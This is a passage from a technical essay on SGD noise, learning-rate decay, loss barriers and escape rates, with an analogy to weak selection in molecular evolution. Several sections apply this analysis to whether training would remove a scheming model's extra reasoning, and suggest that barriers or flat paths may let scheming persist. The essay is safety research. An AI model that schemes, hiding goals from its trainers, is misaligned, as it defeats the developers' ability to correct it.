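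In the experiments with two weights, the equally good solutions formed a line, and the most degenerate one was a single point on it. When the loss curved upward on either side of the line, noise kept pushing the weights off it, and they zigzagged slowly toward that point. When the curvature was zero in every direction, the weights stopped wherever they met the line, although no barrier separated them from the most degenerate point.

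In these models, the noise covariance near a solution is proportional to the Hessian, so there is no noise in directions with zero curvature, and SGD can get stuck. A Bayesian posterior avoids this problem because it assigns probability by loss and volume, which doesn't require moving from one solution to another. Large networks have many more directions in which noise might move the weights away from a solution, so SGD may get stuck less often in them than in these toy models.

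Extra reasoning that changes no outputs is an extreme case, because shortening it leaves the loss on every example unchanged. Both the average gradient and the gradient noise therefore vanish in that direction. A Bayesian learner would favor whichever version takes up more volume in parameter space. Under SGD, only weight decay or noise in other directions could move the parameters from one version to the other.

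## Learning-rate schedules and how fine a difference training can settle

A higher learning rate moves the weights farther in each step, but it also raises the effective temperature T, so the weights fluctuate more widely once they near a minimum. Lowering the rate reduces these fluctuations but slows progress. Developers therefore usually raise the rate during a short warmup and then lower it, often to a tenth of its peak or to zero.

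### The smallest gap at a constant learning rate

If the loss falls by Δ over a distance ℓ, crossing that distance takes ℓ²/(ηΔ) steps. A run of n steps is therefore long enough only if

η ≥ ℓ²/(nΔ)

For the weights to prefer the better end once they can reach it, T = ησ²/(2B) should be no larger than about Δ, so

η ≤ 2BΔ/σ²

Some learning rate meets both conditions only if the first limit is below the second. With N = nB examples in total, this requires

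Δ ≥ ℓσ/√(2N)

At this limit, the better of two equally wide solutions is only 2.7 times as likely as the worse one. For odds of 100 to 1, T has to be 4.6 times smaller than Δ, which roughly doubles the smallest gap that training can settle.

Apart from the factor of √2, this is the earlier condition for a slope to outweigh noise. The combination also gives the learning rate a run needs to reach the limit. In the earlier example (a million steps, batches of 10⁷ tokens, σ = 0.1 and ℓ = 1), the limit is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats, but reaching it takes a learning rate of about 45. SGD becomes unstable in any direction whose curvature exceeds 2/η, so training at that rate would be stable only if the network had no curvature above about 0.04. At a learning rate of 0.1, travel time raises the smallest resolvable gap to 10⁻⁵ nats, about 450 times the limit.

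A few sharp directions can thus limit the learning rate and slow progress along all the flat ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, found that curvature in small language models is very high just after training begins and then drops, so a run needs a warmup before it can use a high learning rate. Momentum may help mainly by allowing a higher learning rate. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) concludes that, along a very flat and nearly straight path, most of the acceleration comes from this higher rate.

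Changing the learning rate during the run can't improve on the limit on a straight slope. The slope moves the weight in proportion to the sum of the learning rates, and noise moves it in proportion to the square root of the sum of their squares. The ratio of the two is largest when all the rates are equal. A linear decay from the peak to zero lowers this ratio by only 13 percent, but it halves the distance the slope moves the weight. Decay helps in curved directions, where a lower rate lets the weights settle closer to the minimum.

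### Agreement with convex theory

A convex loss is bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys. Defazio, Cutkosky and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Linear Decay Learning Rate Schedules and Further Refinements*, proved that if the learning rate falls linearly from D/(G√n) to zero, SGD on a convex loss ends on average within

DG/√n

of the lowest loss. Here D is the starting distance from the best solution and G bounds the typical length of a batch gradient, noise included. When noise in a single direction dominates, G is about σ/√B and the guarantee becomes ℓσ/√N, which agrees with the combined limit up to the factor of √2.

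In *Exact Last-Iterate Bounds and Optimal Stepsizes for Proximal Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Condat and Richtárik (2026) derived the exact worst case for a version of SGD that also handles penalties with sharp corners. The worst case is D²/(4S) plus a noise term for each step, where S is the sum of the learning rates. The first part comes from the distance D and has the same form as the travel-time condition. Later steps damp the noise from earlier ones, which leaves the noise from the last few steps undamped. With a constant learning rate, this multiplies the noise part by about log n. A decreasing schedule avoids this factor, and linear decay achieves the best possible guarantee to leading order.

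The noise in these theorems is the total over all directions. With the total single-token variance of 10,000 from the example with eight processors, the guarantee for a solution at a distance of 1 is about 3 × 10⁻⁵ nats after 10¹³ tokens, a thousand times weaker than for one direction with σ = 0.1. This guarantee covers the worst case, so training may do better along a particular direction.

Convexity also guarantees that the slope toward the better solution is at least Δ/ℓ at the start. In a neural network, the slope may be much weaker at first, as in the search for a hidden direction, or it may point the wrong way because a barrier stands between the two solutions. When there are several minima, the outcome depends on their widths as well as their losses. In that case, the smallest gap training can resolve doesn't necessarily shrink as 1/√N with more data.

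Even so, *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) reports that convex theory describes the training of large models well. Defazio and colleagues found that linear decay matched or beat the other standard schedules on most of their deep-learning tasks. A language model with 162 million parameters reached a perplexity of 18.60 with linear decay, compared with 20.20 at a constant rate, a difference in loss of 0.08 nats. But the best schedule depends on the problem. For least-squares regression, *The Step Decay Schedule* (2019) shows that cutting the rate by a constant factor at intervals does much better than lowering it as a power of the step number.

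### The loss added by jitter

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, describe a whole training run with a simple formula:

expected loss ≈ noiseless loss + ¼ η tr(Σ_batch)

Σ_batch, the covariance of the batch gradient, is the single-example covariance divided by B. The second term is the sum of T/2 over all directions. The derivation assumes that the loss is quadratic and that the learning rate and the noise change slowly compared with the time the weights need to settle. The noiseless loss depends only on the sum of the learning rates so far. Two schedules that have reached the same sum should therefore differ in loss only through the noise term.

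To test this, they trained transformers of about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict small images token by token. They took the loss curves from runs at a constant learning rate, measured the gradient noise after Adam's rescaling, and calculated the expected loss under other schedules. With a single fitted constant of 0.21, close to the theoretical ¼, the calculated losses matched the observed curves well across schedules, model sizes and training lengths. The formula uses gradient noise measured under the schedule being predicted, so the result isn't quite a forecast. They also left out a smaller term for how the noise changes, and including it sometimes made the fit worse in a different type of network.

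They also compared loss curves from models of different sizes. After they subtracted an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid and rescaled each curve by its own final value and training length, the curves nearly coincided. Once the learning rate was falling, the rescaled curves of different models agreed more closely than the losses of repeated runs of one model did.

Dividing by a run's own final loss accounts for much of this. A run whose loss is high by chance late in training will probably still have a high loss at the end, because a low learning rate adds little new noise in between. The division therefore cancels most of the chance variation. The runs still end at different losses, but the rescaled curves can reveal small effects. In a set of simple networks, a poor rule for scaling the learning rate barely changed the final losses of the smaller models but visibly shifted their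 rescaled curves.

If noise depends on η/B, multiplying the batch size by some factor should reduce it as much as dividing the learning rate by that factor. Zhou and colleagues changed the learning rate and batch size of a language model after 10 billion tokens of training. They got nearly the same loss curve whether they divided the learning rate by 16, multiplied the batch size by 16, or divided the learning rate by four and multiplied the batch size by four. Dividing only the learning rate by four gave a noticeably different curve. This pattern is expected for plain SGD, but they used AdamW. Under the square-root rule for Adam, the 16-fold increase in batch size should have matched the fourfold cut in learning rate, so neither rule can be relied on for every model.

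### Rivers and hillsides

The loss of a language model often falls slowly while the learning rate is high, then drops sharply when the rate decays. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) explain this in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* with the river-valley picture, which Liu and colleagues later extended. In this picture, the total loss is the loss on the river plus the extra loss from bouncing up the hillsides.

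Under their assumptions, the distance traveled along the river depends on the sum of the learning rates, while the extra loss depends mainly on the current rate. A run with a high learning rate can therefore be farther downstream than another run and still have a higher loss. Decaying the rate brings the run down to the river, and its progress then shows in the loss. In their theorem, the extra loss for d weights is (d − 1)ησ²/2, where σ² is the batch noise in each direction across the valley. This is proportional to the learning rate, as in Qiu and colleagues' formula, but the constant is twice as large.

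They looked for the valley in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. After training at a constant learning rate, they measured the loss along a straight line between the weights at 20 billion and 25 billion tokens. The loss dipped in the middle, as it would if the two endpoints were on opposite hillsides. When they instead decayed the learning rate over those 5 billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly from one endpoint to the other. *AMUSE* (2026) cites different evidence for the valley. Updates restricted to the few sharpest directions don't reduce the loss enough, while updates in the many flatter directions remain effective.

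The valley may come from differences in how predictable words are. Wen, Li and colleagues studied an artificial language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names. Cities with predictable names produced flat directions in the loss, and cities with varied names produced sharp ones. The model learned the predictable names mainly while the learning rate was high, and the probabilities of the varied names mainly during decay. If real text behaves similarly, decay could quickly remove the extra loss from a speedup if it comes from slightly wrong probabilities for ambiguous words, but any extra loss from missing knowledge would have to shrink before decay.

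For noisy training, however, the theorem assumes a straight river with no noise along it. It therefore leaves out the noise that determines whether SGD can follow a very weak slope downstream.

It also leaves out the entropic force from a narrowing valley, which pushes the weights upstream. In one of Liu and colleagues' worked examples, the curvature grows exponentially along the river, so this force and the slope are both constant. Above a certain learning rate, the force is stronger than the pull of the slope, and the weights move upstream.

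The same reasoning gives a travel time. Suppose that the push over the whole path is equivalent to a rise in loss of kη. The remaining slope is (Δ − kη)/ℓ, so the trip takes

ℓ²/(η(Δ − kη)) steps

The fastest learning rate is Δ/(2k), half the rate at which progress stops, and at that rate the weights take 4kℓ²/Δ² steps to travel the path. Suppose noise adds 0.05 nats at a learning rate of 0.1, and the average curvature rises by 0.1 percent along a path with ℓ = 1. Then k is 5 × 10⁻⁴. For a gap of 10⁻⁵ nats, any rate above 0.02 moves the weights away from the lower loss, and the fastest rate, 0.01, takes 20 million steps. In a valley of constant width, the weights could travel the same path at a rate of 0.1 in a million steps.

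Entropic forces looked weak in Liu and colleagues' short runs, but the researchers caution that valleys may become sharper and the forces stronger with longer training.

### Decaying to zero

*Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) compared learning-rate schedules across hundreds of language models, with the peak rate tuned for each schedule. For a model with 610 million parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, linear decay to zero reached a loss of 2.571 nats, compared with 2.591 for linear decay to a tenth of the peak. The advantage grew with more data. A model trained on 80 tokens per parameter with decay to zero had a lower loss than one trained on 200 with decay to a tenth.

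On a model of 111 million parameters trained with only 2 tokens per parameter, decay to zero was worse at every peak rate they tried. They argue that training first has to move the weights away from their random starting point, which requires large steps, and only later becomes limited by noise. A short run spends most of its time in the first stage. Very small steps also have a drawback in longer runs. Cosine decay to zero, which spends more of the final stretch at tiny rates, gave slightly higher losses than linear decay at every peak rate.

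Learning-rate decay also changes which data the final weights reflect. Weight decay gradually shrinks the contribution of old updates, so at a constant learning rate the most recent batches count most. Lowering the rate makes past updates count more equally, so more of their noise cancels. Bergsma and colleagues found that models fit the last part of their training data unusually closely when the learning rate stayed constant or decayed to a tenth of its peak, but not when it decayed to zero.

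Liu and colleagues argue against decaying the learning rate to zero. In their GPT-2 experiment, a final rate of about a twelfth of the peak gave the lowest loss. But their decay lasted only 1,000 of 10,000 steps, while Bergsma and colleagues lowered the rate throughout the run after warmup. Liu and colleagues calculate that the time needed for a good decay is inversely proportional to both the final rate and the curvature, so a quick decay to zero stops the weights moving along the flatter directions before they have settled there. The two results are compatible if decaying to zero works well only when it is slow enough.

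### The effective learning rate

The nominal learning rate can mislead because a step of a given length changes a large weight matrix proportionally less than a small one. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the effective learning rate as the learning rate divided by the overall size of the matrix. Liu, Zheng and colleagues trained pairs of models with the same initial weights and data order but very different nominal learning rates, adjusting the size of the weights so the effective rates matched at every step.

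The loss curves nearly coincided. In 26 comparisons covering several architectures and optimizers, the average difference over a run had a median of 0.0025 nats and always stayed below 0.005, less than the measured variation between random seeds. The match depended on details of the architecture. Removing one kind of normalization and holding the adjustable scales in another constant raised the average difference from 0.0023 to 0.018 nats.

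This helps explain why weight decay often makes the loss worse at first and better later. Weight decay limits the growth of the weights, which would otherwise lower the effective learning rate too early. The model therefore moves farther but also fluctuates more, so the benefit appears only when the rate drops. Liu, Zheng and colleagues removed weight decay, adjusted the learning rate to restore the same effective rate, and recovered almost the same loss curve.

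In a run with a constant nominal rate, the weights may therefore be able to move much less late in training than the schedule suggests. But the researchers point out that equal loss curves don't imply equal weights. A difference of 0.0025 nats is also 250 times as large as a gap of 10⁻⁵ nats.

### Decay and a small speed cost

Jitter along the path itself may not protect a schemer's extra reasoning. In the example with batches of 10⁷ tokens, T is 5 × 10⁻¹¹ nats at a learning rate of 0.1, so a gap of 10⁻⁶ nats is 20,000 times larger than T before any decay. Lowering the rate can still help remove the extra reasoning by weakening entropic forces from other directions, but it also reduces how far the parameters can move along the path.

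With linear decay to zero, the last tenth of the steps accounts for only 1 percent of the total movement. The table shows the travel-time condition for slopes that first appear at different points in a million-step SGD run with a peak rate of 0.1. The calculation leaves out warmup and treats each slope as straight and unobstructed.

| Part of the run already completed | Sum of remaining learning rates | Smallest gap crossed, distance 1 | Smallest gap crossed, distance 0.1 |
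|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ nats | 2 × 10⁻⁷ nats |
| Half | 12,500 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ nats | 8 × 10⁻⁷ nats |
| 90 percent | 500 | 0.002 nats | 2 × 10⁻⁵ nats |
| 99 percent | 5 | 0.2 nats | 0.002 nats |

A schedule that keeps the learning rate at its peak until the last tenth of training, then decays it linearly, allows ten times as much movement in that last tenth. Adam could also cover the distance faster if the relevant parameters have little gradient noise.

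Training may still make a schemer's extra reasoning faster while the learning rate decays, if a slight adjustment of nearby weights is enough. Replacing that reasoning with a direct disposition to do the task could require the weights to move much farther. If the model becomes a schemer only when the learning rate is already low, SGD may not move the weights far enough to complete the replacement, even if the extra reasoning slows the model down a fair amount.

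## Crossing loss barriers between solutions

A better solution elsewhere in weight space helps training only if SGD can reach it. If the loss first rises along every path there, SGD can cross only through a chance series of gradient errors that push the weights uphill. The barrier is the smallest rise in loss that any path requires, and modest increases in it make crossings far rarer.

### Kramers' escape rate

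In 1940 Hendrik Kramers calculated how often a jostled particle escapes from a valley. *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (Xie, Sato and Sugiyama, 2020) applies this calculation to training. In the simplest version, a single weight sits in a valley with curvature λ_a at the bottom. The barrier rises h above the bottom and has downward curvature λ_b at its top. Gradient noise is the same everywhere, so the effective temperature T is constant.

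If crossings are rare, the weight settles in the valley between them. Its probability density p falls off as exp(−(rise in loss)/T), and the total probability of finding it in the valley is

P = p(bottom) × √(2πT/λ_a)

Now measure time as the number of steps multiplied by η. The flow of probability past a point combines the pull of the slope L′ with the spreading caused by noise:

J = −pL′ − Tp′ = −T exp(−L/T) × (slope of exp(L/T) p)

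In a slow, steady leak, J is the same all along the path, and p is close to zero beyond the barrier. Integrating from the bottom to the far side gives

J = T p(bottom) exp(−h/T) × √(λ_b/(2πT))

because nearly all of the integral comes from the region around the top. Dividing J by P gives the escape rate, and multiplying by η converts it to a rate per step:

crossings per step = (η/2π) √(λ_a λ_b) × exp(−h/T)

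The average wait is the reciprocal. With η = 0.1 and both curvatures equal to 0.1, it is 628 steps multiplied by exp(h/T).

| Barrier | exp(h/T) | Average wait, steps | Chance of crossing in a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5T | 148 | 93,000 | over 99.9% |
| 10T | 22,000 | 14 million | 7% |
| 20T | 490 million | 300 billion | 0.0003% |

Doubling the barrier squares the exponential factor in the crossing rate. Halving the learning rate has the same effect because it halves the noise temperature T, so most crossings stop once the learning rate decays.

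In this example, a million-step run typically crosses barriers of up to about 7T. At the temperature estimated earlier for GPT-2-small, 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ nats, that is only about 2 × 10⁻⁷ nats. The choice of curvatures hardly matters, since even dividing the 628 steps by 100 would raise the limit by less than 5T.

With many weights, the wait to cross a barrier also depends on the width of the pass. For each direction across the path, Kramers' formula multiplies the wait by the square root of the ratio of the curvature at the top to the curvature at the bottom. If 1,000 directions are each 1 percent more curved at the top than at the bottom, the wait is about 145 times longer, the same increase as raising the barrier by about 5T.

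Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, measured escapes in a linear network with 170 parameters. From random initial weights, the network reached the best solution in about 10 epochs (passes through the data). When they started it in a worse solution, produced by training with a stronger penalty on large weights, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs, even though the better solution existed throughout, and then escaped abruptly.

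They then varied the learning rate and found that the logarithm of the escape time rose almost linearly with 1/T, as Kramers' formula predicts. But the slope implied a barrier of 0.15, while the lowest path out of the valley climbed only 0.003. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the difference to the many other directions. This explanation seems incomplete, because in the formula above those directions multiply the escape time by a constant and leave the slope unchanged.

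### What the loss gap changes

Suppose the better solution lies Δ below the worse one. The climb out of the worse solution is h and the climb back is h + Δ. If the two valleys are equally wide,

(forward crossing rate) / (backward crossing rate) = exp(Δ/T)

which gives the same long-run odds as the Gibbs distribution. But Δ doesn't appear in the forward rate. With a barrier of 20T, the average wait for a forward crossing is 300 billion steps whether the better solution is lower by T or by 1,000T. The barrier and the temperature determine how often crossings happen, and the loss gap determines only how much rarer the return trips are.

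A speed penalty could still help by lowering the barrier. If the extra reasoning raises the loss at the scheming solution but has disappeared by the top of the barrier, the barrier is lower by the full penalty. A penalty of T would then shorten the wait to cross it by a factor of 2.7. If the reasoning is still running at the top, the penalty raises the loss at both points equally and the wait stays the same.

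### Corrections for SGD's noise

Xie and colleagues replaced the equal noise in Kramers' formula with noise proportional to curvature, which they observed in small networks. A direction with curvature λ then has its own temperature, ηλ/(2B), and the exponent h/T becomes

h × (s/T_a + (1 − s)/T_b)

where T_a and T_b are the temperatures along the escape direction at the bottom and the top, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the path. Doubling both curvatures halves the exponent, so SGD leaves sharp valleys exponentially faster than flat ones. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) derives the rates in both directions and also finds that SGD's noise favors the flatter valley more than equal noise would.

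The derivation assumes that the loss is approximately quadratic near the bottom of the valley and the top of the barrier, that the weights settle before they escape, and that noise is weak compared with the barrier. Xie and colleagues tested the formula on a ten-dimensional test function and on small networks, repeating each escape 100 times. For escapes that took between 50 and 100,000 steps, the logarithm of the escape rate varied with batch size, learning rate and sharpness as predicted. They varied sharpness by rescaling the weights, so they did not compare naturally occurring sharp and flat solutions.

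Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, added the fact that noise often grows with the loss. For mean-square loss, they derive a gradient variance proportional to both loss and curvature, which makes the temperature ηλL/B at loss L. The weights therefore get hotter as they climb. Adding up (rise in loss)/(temperature) along the way gives

(B/(ηλ)) × ln(loss at top / loss at bottom)

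so the escape rate is a power of the ratio of the two losses. The full exponent also contains a correction for the number of sharp directions. *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) likewise finds that the escape time grows as a power of the barrier height instead of exponentially.

For a language model, this correction is probably small. If the loss is 2.5 nats and the barrier is 0.001 nats, the logarithm is almost exactly 0.001/2.5, and the formula reduces to Kramers' formula with a temperature of 2.5ηλ/B. The correction matters much more when fine-tuning brings the loss near zero. Climbing from a loss of 0.001 to 0.002 is as hard as climbing from 1 to 2, and at exactly zero loss SGD cannot escape because there is no noise.

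Mori and colleagues assume Gaussian noise, small steps, and movement confined to a few sharp directions that stay fixed throughout the valley. They also assume that an example's loss is unrelated to how its output depends on the weights. They confirmed in image classifiers that noise was roughly proportional to loss late in training. They tested the escape formula less directly, by measuring how long the loss took to exceed a threshold, first in linear regression, which has no barriers, and then in a network with ten hidden units.

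A more general approach uses the quasi-potential, the least forcing from noise needed to move the weights from a minimum to a given point, over all possible paths. *Quasi-potential as an implicit regularizer for the loss function* (2019) shows that the pattern of noise across directions can change where the weights leave a valley as well as when. Azizian and colleagues prove that downhill stretches need no forcing and that the total forcing needed is at least proportional to the largest climb that no path can avoid. If the loss has no local minima worse than the best solution, the time to reach that solution does not grow exponentially as the learning rate falls. These theorems require some noise in every direction, which networks with very flat directions may not have.

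Ibayashi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Exponential escape efficiency of SGD from sharp minima in non-stationary regime*, use the quasi-potential to avoid assuming that the weights have settled or follow a particular path. They still assume a quadratic loss, noise proportional to curvature and a very low learning rate. Their exponent is proportional to h/√λ instead of h/λ. The difference seems to come from their definition of effort, which divides by the square root of the noise variance, whereas the standard definition divides by the variance. In one dimension, Kramers' formula supports h/λ. They tested their result on a network with one hidden layer by timing exits from a region around a minimum. They did not time crossings into another solution.

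None of these formulas was designed for large-scale training. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) lists three gaps: the noise isn't vanishingly small, optimizers such as AdamW carry running averages from step to step, and the loss landscape for one part of a network changes as the rest learns. The changing landscape could help, since a barrier present early in training might disappear later.

### Low-loss paths between trained networks

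*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) points out that a path along which the loss never rises has no barrier. There is good evidence that separately trained networks are often connected by paths of low loss, a property called mode connectivity. To find such a path, researchers can draw a curve between two trained networks with a movable point in the middle, then train that point to lower the loss along the whole curve. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) describes two 2018 studies that used methods of this kind and found paths of almost equal loss between image classifiers.

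*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reports similar paths between small transformers that had learned modular addition, with the loss staying below 0.0015 along each path. This is low by ordinary standards, but a barrier of 0.0015 nats would be more than 50,000 times the estimated temperature of GPT-2-small. The highest point on a known path is only an upper limit on the barrier, which may be zero. Still, a path that looks flat on a graph can contain a climb that SGD would never make.

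The loss usually rises much higher along straight paths between solutions. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, averaged the weights of independently trained Pythia models (a family of open language models) in varying proportions. The loss rose by 4.6 to 9.9 nats between the endpoints. Much of this rise came from differences that don't change what a network computes, such as the order of its units. After they transformed both models to align them, the barriers fell to between 0.18 and 0.86 nats, though OLMo-7B had a notably higher barrier. SGD doesn't make these transformations, so a low barrier after alignment doesn't mean SGD has a short route between the original weights.

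*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that straight low-loss paths also appear between models that share their early training. This is closer to the case of a schemer and an honest model that branch from the same pretrained network. But a shared starting point doesn't always prevent a barrier. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) compared fine-tuned text classifiers on three tasks. Models that handled unusual test cases in the same way had no barrier on the straight path between them, while models that handled them differently tended to have one, even though the loss was measured on ordinary data.

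A schemer and an honest model would also behave alike on training data and differently elsewhere, so there may be a loss barrier between them. However, a curved path might go around it. *Deep Model Fusion* (2023), a survey, reports that networks relying on different input features lack straight low-loss paths between them but can be joined by curved ones.

### Entropic confinement

Even a path with no barrier in the loss can be hard for SGD to follow. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab tested whether entropic forces, which push noisy weights toward flatter regions, keep networks near the solutions they started from (*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, December 2025).

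Researchers trained image classifiers from different random seeds and joined pairs of them with low-loss paths. The loss was often lower in the middle of a path than at the ends, but the curvature rose sharply away from the ends. They then placed a network partway along a path and trained it with SGD, moving it back to the nearest point on the path after every 15 steps. The network drifted back to the nearer end, even where the loss rose along the way. It moved faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as expected of an entropic force. Adam and SGD with momentum produced a stronger effect than plain SGD.

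In another experiment, networks shared the first part of their training and then saw the data in different orders. The longer they trained together, the smaller the bump in loss between the finished networks. The bump in curvature persisted through longer shared training than the bump in loss did, which suggests that entropic barriers matter more late in training.

The experiments give good evidence of a force along these paths, but weaker evidence that it confines networks during ordinary training, because without the repeated corrections the networks drifted off the path in other directions. Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that their path-finding methods may favor certain kinds of path. SGD's bias toward flat regions also partly determined the endpoints, while the search for the middle of the path mainly minimized loss, so a flatter route could exist.

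A tiny change in curvature could have a similar effect in a language model. If 5 million directions are on average 0.001 percent more curved in the middle of a level path, Kramers' formula makes the wait about 70 billion times longer. If the noise is equal in every direction, lowering the learning rate weakens the entropic force and the random motion along the path by the same factor, so it doesn't remove this obstacle the way it can on a downhill path.

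### Three routes away from scheming

Suppose a scheming solution has a loss 10⁻⁵ nats higher than a non-scheming solution at a distance of 1 from it. With the earlier settings of η = 0.1, σ = 0.1 and batches of 10⁷ tokens, T is 5 × 10⁻¹¹ nats. The table compares three shapes for the path between the two solutions, leaving out entropic forces.

| Path | Average time to cross | Effect of doubling the loss gap |
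|---|---|---|
| Steady downhill slope | 1 million steps | Halves the time |
| Flat, with the whole drop at the far end | About 100 billion steps | Almost none |
| Barrier of 10⁻⁶ nats | More than e²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ steps | None, unless the barrier also falls |

On the flat path, only noise moves the weights until they reach the drop. Xie and colleagues conclude that this movement is negligible if noise is proportional to curvature. The barrier is only a tenth of the loss gap, but it makes the better solution unreachable. Using the GPT-2-small temperature would shrink the exponent from 20,000 to about 38, which is still too large for a crossing to be practical.

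Even a large measured speed penalty for scheming wouldn't show that training removes schemers, unless there is also evidence of a path away from scheming along which loss decreases most of the way.

### Telling the cases apart

Researchers with a scheming model and a similar honest one could search for a path between them and measure the loss and curvature along it. Finding a path along which the loss falls all the way would rule out a loss barrier, but failing to find one would be little evidence that a barrier exists. Detecting a rise of 10⁻⁶ nats could take about 900 million tokens, as in the earlier comparison of two models.

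Researchers could also train many copies of the schemer at different learning rates and measure how long each takes to change. With plain SGD and a fixed batch size, doubling the learning rate should halve the time on a downhill path and quarter it on a flat one. Across a barrier, it should reduce the exponential factor in the crossing time to its square root. The times should also vary widely between copies if the change depends on rare crossings, and much less if a steady slope moves the weights.

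Existing experiments with misaligned models don't separate these cases. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, which made it give harmful answers on other subjects. Different learning schedules produced no clearly different solutions, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the runs had reached one minimum or several. The model also wasn't a schemer. Researchers could deliberately train a schemer and run the tests on it, but the path out of it might differ from the path out of one that arose by itself.

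## Weak selection in molecular evolution as a comparison

Biologists have long asked how small a disadvantage natural selection can remove despite the effects of chance. Their mathematics partly matches that of SGD, and they can compare many species with different levels of noise. Evolution is therefore a useful check on the idea that small disadvantages can persist in a noisy search, although it differs from training in several important ways.

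### Selection, drift and fixation

A genetic variant's fitness is the average number of offspring its carriers leave. Its selection coefficient, s, is its fitness divided by that of the usual variant, minus 1. If its carriers leave 0.01 percent fewer offspring than carriers of the usual variant, s is −0.0001.

Chance also affects which variants spread, because each generation descends from a finite, partly random sample of the last. This causes random changes in a variant's frequency, called genetic drift. A variant that spreads to the whole population has reached fixation. The lecture notes *Population genetics* (2024) point out that drift and mutation often matter more than selection at the molecular scale, because many mutations have little or no effect on fitness.

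The effective population size, N, is the size of an idealized, randomly reproducing population with the same amount of drift as the real one. It is usually far smaller than the actual number of individuals. According to *High Transcriptional Error Rates Vary as a Function of Gene Expression Level*, competing selection at neighboring genes may also limit how well selection works, so the number of individuals is a poor guide to how effective selection is. Similarly, a training batch of correlated tokens is less informative than one with the same number of independent tokens.

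In 1962 Motoo Kimura derived the chance that a single new mutation reaches fixation. For organisms with one copy of each gene, it is

chance of fixation = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

If the mutation has no effect on fitness, its chance of taking over the population is 1/N, because each of the N copies in the population is equally likely to do so. The table gives the chance for a mutation with s = −0.0001.

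| Effective population size | Chance of fixation | Chance for a neutral mutation | Harmful ÷ neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0009 | 0.001 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.00003 | 0.0001 | 31% |
| 100,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.00001 | 0.000004% |

The same mutation is almost neutral in the smallest population and has practically no chance of becoming fixed in the largest. For small s, the last column depends only on the product Ns. Selection works reliably when the magnitude of s is at least several times 1/N. *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts* describes selection as decisive when the magnitude of Ns is far above 10 and negligible when it is far below 1.

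### Small costs that persist

In 1973 Tomoko Ohta proposed that many mutations fall near this limit. Her nearly neutral theory predicts that small populations will accumulate mildly harmful mutations that large populations remove. *Half a Century of Controversy* (Galtier, 2024) reviews extensive evidence for this from plants and animals. In species with presumably small effective populations, mutations that change a protein become fixed more often relative to mutations that don't. Regulatory DNA also decays faster in primates than in rodents, which have larger effective populations.

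Michael Lynch extended the idea to cellular traits such as the accuracy of DNA copying. Under his drift-barrier hypothesis, selection improves a trait until the next improvement is too small to overcome drift, so species with larger effective populations should have lower mutation rates. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* reports that rates per generation are two to three orders of magnitude higher in vertebrates than in single-celled eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), as the hypothesis predicts. *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life* (Sung, Ackerman and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar pattern for small insertions and deletions in 14 species.

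These correlations need some caution because biologists often estimate effective population size by dividing genetic variation by the mutation rate, so errors in the rate can create an inverse relationship. It is also unclear whether the hypothesis explains differences among mammals. But some experimental evidence suggests that mutation rates are not simply at a physical minimum. In *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum*, laboratory populations that lacked one DNA repair system quickly evolved lower mutation rates by other means.

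The closest biological parallel to a schemer's wasted computation is the energy a cell uses on a useless trait. *Bioenergetics and the Evolution of Cellular Traits* (Schavemaker and Lynch, 2025) treats that energy, as a share of the cell's total budget, as a baseline fitness penalty. In yeast, a duplicate of the median gene uses about 0.005 percent of the budget. A penalty of that size exceeds 1/N, where N is the effective population size, only when N is above about 20,000. Yeast's effective population is large enough for selection to act against the duplication of any gene. In the worm *C. elegans* and the plant *Arabidopsis*, many gene duplications use too little energy for selection to act against them.

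Even in yeast, for a gene with median activity, selection can act on a change in the amount of protein only if the change is more than 2 percent. Smaller changes can spread by drift.

The energy share is only a starting estimate of the harm. In one experiment, researchers made bacteria produce the proteins for digesting lactose when no lactose was present. The slowdown in growth was more than proportional to the energy used, perhaps because the extra proteins interfered with other processes.

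Genome size fits the theory less well. Galtier reports that effective population size predicts genome size in some comparisons but not in others. One possible reason is that most small additions of noncoding DNA reduce fitness so little that they are effectively neutral in nearly every species, while large changes affect fitness enough for selection to act on them in every species. A noise threshold predicts differences between species only for reductions in fitness that are above the threshold in some species and below it in others.

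### Population size as inverse temperature

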